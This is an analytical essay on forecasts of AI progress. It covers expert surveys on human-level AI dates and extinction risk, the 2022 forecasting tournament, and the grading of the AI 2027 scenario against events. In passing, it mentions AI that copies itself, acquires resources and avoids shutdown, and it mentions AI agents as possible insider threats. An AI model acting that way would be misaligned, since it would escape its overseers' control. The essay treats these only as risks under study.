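One group read a short version of the argument that progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance". Another group estimated the chance that HLMI would make technology improve about ten times faster, with medians of 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. A third group gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty. These answers are reasonably consistent with each other, and they barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved a great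 deal.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been if the past decade had seen only half as much of some input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. If that is right, automating AI researchers would speed up progress less than *AI 2027* depicts. However, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

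### Extinction and loss of control

The survey had three versions of its question about the worst outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording of each.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
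| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People could also use AI to make weapons, for example. The chance of extinction through loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance of extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents still put it higher, probably because naming a particular route to disaster makes the disaster easier to picture.

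The medians exaggerate this effect. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far from a doubling. The 2022 survey had the same medians, 5% and 10%. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

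The format of the answer seems to matter more. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the mean for any version of the direct question. If anything, it should have been higher, because this question assumed that HLMI would exist and also covered disasters short of extinction. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may have lowered the number. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is true of the medians but not of the means.

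A 2023 study by Karger and others found a much larger effect. Some college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got an ordinary question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace doubts that this undermines her own results. She argues that a person who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Her argument makes it unlikely that researchers who answered 5% meant "almost never", but it doesn't show that they would have given the same answer after seeing examples of unlikely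 events.

Respondents' views on how fast AI should develop also depended on the exact question. In 2023, respondents chose which speed of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted that far in three years, but the two percentages can't measure the shift because the 2023 question had no option to stop and asked what would make respondents optimistic, not what they favored.

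### One date from thousands of answers

Headline dates such as 2047 depend on calculations as well as on survey answers. Each respondent gives only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time, then average all the curves for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

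Adamczewski tested both steps. The original curves are gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through all three points, so the fit was sometimes poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match all three points exactly, but this hardly changed the overall result.

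The second step matters much more. Take five imaginary respondents:

| Year | Their probabilities | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 0%, 5%, 10%, 80%, 95% | 38% | 10% |
| 2100 | 5%, 60%, 90%, 100%, 100% | 71% | 90% |

A few confident people raise the mean in the early years, and a few doubters lower it in the later years. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these minorities are, so it starts lower than the mean and ends higher. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

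He also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each equal weight, because he regards them as two wordings of one question.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging the responses and isn't any respondent's considered forecast. Some respondents wrote "never", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents expect something never to happen, the mean probability can't rise above 80%, however sure everyone else is. A few more who expect it to take many centuries will also keep the mean low for a long time.

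Adamczewski's preferred method moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073 using the same answers, though he has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement. Another well-regarded method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the lower answer is 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the mean stays at about 5%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because so many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

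Merging the forecasts for tasks and occupations is also debatable, because two groups gave contradictory answers and merging them produces an intermediate date that neither group named. But he has a practical reason for doing it. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey, and seven reported at least one of the two headline forecasts. Six of those gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, so readers had mostly seen only the earlier date.

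Adamczewski would report that the median expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than give a single year. He would also show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%. For occupations, answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a date in the middle represents few people's views.

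### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The most common objection is that 85% of the researchers didn't respond. One reader commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, that the many researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the results were biased toward alarm.

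AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or good for a survey with such a long mailing list, and that a larger survey of AI researchers managed only 4%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. The survey showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, which is why only a few hundred people answered certain questions. Some critics assumed that the rest had skipped them, but on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often was about when AI could replace AI researchers, and 10% left it blank.

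The best evidence that highly worried respondents did not produce the 5% median comes from people with little interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar was still 5%.

A milder bias could still have changed it. On the question about HLMI's long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to the "extremely bad" outcome. With a response rate of 15%, the share among all the researchers contacted would fall to half if the share among non-respondents were 48.6%:

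0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 48.6% = 50%

People who answer surveys could well differ from people who don't by nine percentage points. AI Impacts found a difference that large within its own sample, where only 48% of respondents with at least twenty years in their field put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. So the median of 5% could easily be a little too high. Even then, nearly half of all researchers would see at least a 5% chance of disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who work on AI aren't worried about it.

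Known differences in response rates skew the results in more than one direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond. Those who did expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else and gave higher estimates of the risk, so more responses from this group would have made the results more alarming.

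### Inconsistent answers from people with no record

Grace and colleagues also accept that their respondents contradict one another, that the answers shift with the wording, and that the respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting. They defend the survey by citing the accuracy of averaged guesses and the respondents' familiarity with the technology.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of wording, however, because a change of wording shifts the whole group's answers in the same direction. Using several versions and reporting them all, as the team does, at least shows readers how much the answers depend on wording. It also gives a rough lower limit for the error. If two questions should give the same date but the answers are 69 years apart, at least one answer is off by at least 34.5 years.

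AI Impacts also argues that guesses about the future are unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology has to guess what the technology will do, and it would do better to hear many informed guesses than to rely on its own unstated ones. This argument is a good reason to run the survey, but it only weakly supports planning around the year 2047. Grace says the results should be treated as rough estimates and prompt more careful analysis.

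### Famous mathematics problems

For a long time, there was little to check the researchers' long-range forecasts against. Mathematics has now supplied a test. The 2023 survey asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible for AI. Most had an even chance within ten years, but a few were expected to take much longer:

| Task | Even chance by, in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 |
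| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2050 |

The famous mathematics problems came last of all 39 tasks, a decade after wiring a house.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and posted the report in September 2026. According to Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the same month the report appeared, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

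The survey's definition makes the forecast error slightly larger. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the milestone was reached some time before the problem was solved. Unlike LEAP's version of the question, this one doesn't depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting the proof.

A median of thirty years does leave some chance of an early result. If respondents had thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year that it had not yet happened, a median of thirty years would imply this chance of seeing it within 21 months (1.75 years):

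1 − 0.5^(1.75 / 30) = 4%

One surprise of that size would be unremarkable among 39 tasks, but respondents misjudged AI's progress across mathematics, a field close to their own. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, so the forecast of 2045 for publishable theorems was also far too late.

Other forecasters did better, but still poorly. LEAP's median expert gave about a 20% chance of a solution by 2030, under stricter rules. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who saw the progress coming. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy" when he made it.

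## Whether accurate short-run forecasts support a long-run view

The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054 were wrong by 28 years. It is less clear whether that should lower anyone's trust in their dates for human-level AI or their estimates of the risk of extinction. Those forecasts may not resolve for decades, so people often judge them by the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. But a good record favors a long-run view only if the results were more likely under that view than under its rivals:

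odds on view A against view B = earlier odds × (chance of the results if A is right / chance if B is right)

If both views implied the same results, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however accurate the forecasts were.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to compare short-run and long-run forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the Institute's other posts swap the two numbers, but Williams must be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study threats to humanity in general.

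Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some resolving within two years and some in 2100. They then worked in teams, debated their forecasts and revised them over four stages. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

The Institute could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. Rose Hadshar reports that people who did well at this gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and someone who shares a group's low estimates will find them easier to predict.

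The table gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
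| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

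### Scores on the resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI. The MATH benchmark contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

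| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the superforecasters had expected the first olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

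Better language models produced all four results, so someone who had guessed right about those models would have done well on every one. Together, the results may therefore favor the experts' forecasts by little more than one of the ratios does alone, between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to one, but that assumes the results are independent. The results in the table also test only forecasts of AI's abilities, not forecasts of what AI would do to humanity.

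Forecasters who expected more from technology were not always more accurate. On two questions, climate experts expected more progress than superforecasters and were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

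Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Members of the public with a college education did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A person could therefore score well by expecting little change. People who worry about AI dispute that expecting little change is sound for the rest of the century, and these questions could hardly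 test whether it is.

The Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a strong link better than a modest one, because luck affects scores on 38 questions. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, and skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores:

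observed correlation = 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so a link of this size could easily have gone undetected. The scores also covered every subject in the tournament, so they might not reveal a link between views on AI risk and skill at forecasting AI in particular.

### The disagreement is mostly about later events

Even a perfect measure of short-run forecasting skill might not have distinguished between the two sides. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about AI's near future than about its dangers.

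*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, where they could not soon be proved wrong. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that supports their beliefs when nobody will check the answer. But the worried participants would have made the same forecasts if they thought the danger begins only once AI surpasses people, and did not expect that to happen by 2030. This would not explain the paper's other finding, that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

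Different timelines explain part of the gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' extinction forecasts, but not most of it. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the supposition and six times under it, though these ratios are rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Superforecasters whom the benchmark results had convinced that such AI was coming could therefore put the risk at 1%, half the experts' original median, without contradicting themselves.

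For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people skeptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk by 2100. At the end, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

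One of the best questions for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Questions about progress in many ordinary AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects, which surveys ask most often, were not strong candidates.

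Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what a fairly informative question looks like with two imaginary participants, each considering a different event that has a 20% chance of happening:

| Participant | Risk estimate now | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The concerned participant's estimates are consistent, since 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%. In either case, she remains more worried than the skeptic.

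Skeptics and concerned participants gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

Near-term results can directly inform a long-run forecast when an explicit model connects the two. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then calculates when someone could afford it. The median date was 2050 with Cotra's own inputs in 2020, and about 2090 with the tournament superforecasters' forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

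Some of those inputs soon proved wrong. By the time the Institute published the comparison, the price of computation was outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's forecast, which was also wrong. Someone who trusts the model should therefore expect transformative AI earlier than 2090. But the superforecasters' inputs implied a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and they gave 3.75% when asked directly, so they evidently didn't trust the model. Correcting their view of hardware prices might not have changed their forecast for transformative AI.

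### Short and long timelines in the AI 2025 survey

Epoch AI made a similar comparison for human-level AI using AI Digest's 2025 survey. It split the survey's respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the five benchmark questions, where higher scores are better.

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
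| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

People with later dates did slightly better, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The gap is tiny compared with the range of scores on the leaderboard, from about −6 to 2. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.09 in favor of the early group to 0.24 in favor of the later one, so either group could be somewhat better.

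Forecasters who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This would have made them more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where the overall median was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. The groups' ranking by accuracy could reverse in another year with different surprises.

The later group also wasn't very skeptical. Going by the survey's overall figures, about four-fifths of its members expected HLMI between 2031 and 2040. Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031 at one point, would have belonged to this group even though he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The comparison can't show how well people who expect human-level AI in 2070 would have done.

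When it announced the next survey, AI Futures Project noted that respondents' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts had been about right. It wrote that this "would naively indicate" that the world was approximately on track for HLMI in 2030. The word "naively" is needed because the same argument supports other dates equally well. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as accurately as the others, so by this reasoning the world is also on track for HLMI after 2030. In the formula above, the fraction is close to 1.

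The argument leaves out a belief about how benchmark scores relate to human-level AI. Suppose two people both forecast the 2025 score on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning engineering, exactly right. They could continue to agree about the scores for years and still expect HLMI at very different times. One expects it in 2030 because they think AI a little better than that score implies could run a research project. The other expects it in 2050 because they think the hard part is everything the test leaves out, such as huge codebases and unwritten goals.

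Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in much this way. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, which he considers quite early by most people's standards. Only evidence from AI's use in messy work, such as how much it speeds up whole research projects, could favor one view over the other. The survey's revenue question came closer to providing such evidence than its benchmark questions did. Revenue almost twice the forecast is evidence against the view that high benchmark scores would bring in few customers, but $30 billion is a tiny fraction of what employers pay for work that people can do remotely.

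The 2025 results do give some support to short timelines. A stall in benchmark scores would have been harder to reconcile with HLMI in 2030 than with HLMI in 2050, so the lack of a stall should raise confidence in the 2030 forecast a little. It should also raise confidence in any other view that predicted the same scores.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared different groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

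Company leaders' accuracy is hard to compare with that of the other groups. Experts, superforecasters and the public answered set questions on the LEAP panel, whereas company leaders choose what to predict, often give no probability and may be trying to attract investors. Anyone scoring the leaders has to decide which of their many statements to count. People are also more likely to remember a bold claim that came true, such as Eric Schmidt's about mathematics, than one that did not.

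Whether the leaders' error is small also depends on how it is measured. If a forecaster predicts an event in six months and it takes 18, they expected progress to be three times as fast as it was. The median LEAP expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% at the end of 2030, a little over five years ahead, and AI passed that within about 13 months. Progress was about five times as fast as the experts expected. The leaders' error is still smaller in this example, but the difference is less than "slightly too optimistic" suggests.

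The choice of topics also favors optimists, because early results on record scores can only show that a forecast was too low. A ranking based on employment and economic growth would put cautious forecasters first, and company leaders who predicted that jobs would disappear quickly would do badly.

Nor do several misses in the same direction amount to several separate failures. The same new models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and brought in revenue. When *n* results all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as informative as this many independent results:

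*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five results with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent results. The 0.7 is only a guess, used to illustrate how much correlation can reduce the evidence from five questions.

A single period of fast progress makes anyone who always expects fast progress look accurate. Suppose one group predicts a 10-point rise in a benchmark score every year and another always predicts 50 points. The second group will look much better in a year when the score rises by 45, and the first in a year when it rises by 5, although neither has learned anything about AI. Forecasters who expected in early 2025 that progress would return to its older, slower trend were wrong, but their forecast was reasonable.

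Earlier forecasts partly answer this objection, at least for superforecasters and experts. In the tournament's 2022 forecasts, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than experts did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another experiment, run by computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters were still forecasting too little progress. Three exercises with the same result are good evidence that, in recent years, AI experts have forecast AI's abilities better than generalists have.

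However, all three took place after 2020. Hadshar reports that one of the tournament's teams argued for longer timelines on the grounds that AI is about 75 years old and many optimistic predictions about it have failed. In a comparison covering those decades, the experts might not have been more accurate.

The order may already be changing, since by the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters expecting human-level AI slightly earlier than experts did. People who have been too cautious can correct themselves, as Todd did at the end of 2025, so a group's past errors don't show which way its current forecasts are wrong.

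### Longer-range tests

Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one longer-range study by Philip Tetlock (who pioneered the study of superforecasters) and others. In that study, experts beat simple historical averages on some types of political question even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. This result is modestly encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the questions were about slow-moving features of world politics.

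The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the tournament participants' accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. It also wants to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other subjects. Both projects would test whether skill on one set of questions carries over to another, which a ranking of groups can't do.

One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. A "yes" would be much stronger evidence for the experts' forecast (nine to one) than a "no" would be for the superforecasters' (1.09 to one, which is 99% divided by 91%).

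## Testing the AI 2027 scenario against events

*AI 2027* gives dates for dozens of developments, whereas a survey question asks for one number on one date. Most of these developments come well before the superintelligence that people disagree about, so anyone can check how closely events are following the scenario's path to it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in February 2026 and put the pace of events at about 65% of the scenario's. In August, with their colleague Brendan Halstead, they raised that to between 70% and 90%. By November they thought AI was speeding up its own development sooner than the scenario had depicted.

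### How the method works

The AI Futures Project describes a method in which a forecaster writes a detailed trajectory with dates, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving along the trajectory and shifts the rest of the forecast to match that pace.

That speed is the pace multiplier. A natural way to calculate it for a single indicator is:

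pace multiplier = months the scenario took to reach a value / months reality took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly 0.4 times the scenario's pace. Lifland has graded it at 44%.

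The last step stretches the timeline:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace multiplier

The scenario's takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027. Counting from the beginning of April 2025, it starts after 21 months and ends after 33. At 65% speed, those become:

21 / 0.65 = 32.3 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 = 50.8 months, or June 2029

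Most of this delay is extrapolation. By the end of 2025, nine months had passed and events had covered about six months of the scenario, which put them three months behind. If events had kept pace with the scenario from then on, the takeoff would have started in April 2027. The other eight months of delay come from assuming that the slower pace would continue.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress to slow further because they thought AI companies' computing power and staff would grow less quickly. Accounting for this slowdown moved the projected takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts were later still, with Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

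A multiplier below 1 is consistent with what Kokotajlo and colleagues believed in 2025, because the scenario depicted the year they thought most likely, and their median estimates were later. One of them commented on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's list of forecasts, that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

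### The February 2026 grading

The scenario's leading company is fictional, so the graders had to choose real counterparts. For revenue and valuation they used OpenAI.

| Indicator | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
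| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Near the scenario's starting value | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | Mostly as depicted | About 1 |

The entry for computing power is particularly uncertain. AI Futures Project estimated that no company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, whereas the scenario includes much larger training runs. But companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders could have missed a larger run.

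No single overall grade follows from the table. The graders first averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% or 66%, depending on the kind of average. Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second approach comes out higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged only 0.53:

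(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) / 15 = 0.75

Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to average categories because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason to give computing power less weight. It doesn't say how much weight each of the others should get, and the choice moves the forecast a long way:

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
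|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Projecting from single indicators would give a much wider range of dates. The time horizon, at 1.04 times the scenario's pace, would put the start of the takeoff in December 2026, while uplift, at 0.17 times, would put it in the summer of 2035. Averaging the indicators makes sense only if fast progress on one can make up for slow progress on another. If the takeoff requires enough progress on all of them, its date depends on the slowest.

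The time-horizon grade has two values because the graph that AI Futures Project shared in 2025 mistakenly showed a faster trajectory than the project's model produced. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Both values come from the same measurements, but the stretching formula turns them into takeoff dates almost a year apart. The graders argue for 1.04 because the model was what they believed, though a reader checking the forecast as published would use 0.66.

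### Predictions without numbers

The graders also checked the scenario's text and found most of it on pace. In the scenario, AI agents for everyday tasks struggled to attract users in mid-2025, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Both happened, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

Some of these successes deserve little credit. The scenario describes a company that trains its model to follow a written specification of good behavior, which the authors admit was already true when they wrote it. Others depend on a generous reading. The authors counted bioweapon capabilities as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, although OpenAI had done so as a precaution.

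The clearest miss was the gap between companies. In the scenario, the leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated the real lead at zero to two months. This matters beyond the score because the scenario's companies and governments make their riskiest choices under pressure from competitors.

The scenario's main error for mid-2026 was about China. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring computing power for them. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that this doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario was about right on the size of China's lag, with China's best models roughly seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with six in the scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that the scenario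 gives its leading company, because AI agents inside the companies might count as insider threats.

### The August 2026 regrading

In July, AI Futures Project added a note to the February grading that put the pace nearer 75%. The full update in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the indicators and the averaging method.

Part of the rise may come from changes in what was graded. The graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been well behind pace, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into separate estimates for public models and models that companies use internally. Removing expired predictions is reasonable, but it means that the difference between the new figure and the earlier 65% is not a reliable measure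 of acceleration.

The authors said their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. They thought AI had become much more prominent over the year, even though their chosen poll showed no increase. They may be right, but switching to a better poll after seeing the result would remove one of their few predictions that could clearly turn out wrong.

Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The scenario's leading company has $55 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed $65 billion in July. Subtracting the commission Anthropic pays cloud companies would still leave about $60 billion.

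The time horizon is harder to grade. A central trajectory from the original model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The project's newer model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, reaches about a working year, or 2,000 hours. METR's record in May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in under eight months, so the measured time horizon could fall far short of both values even if AI research were speeding up as the scenario depicts.

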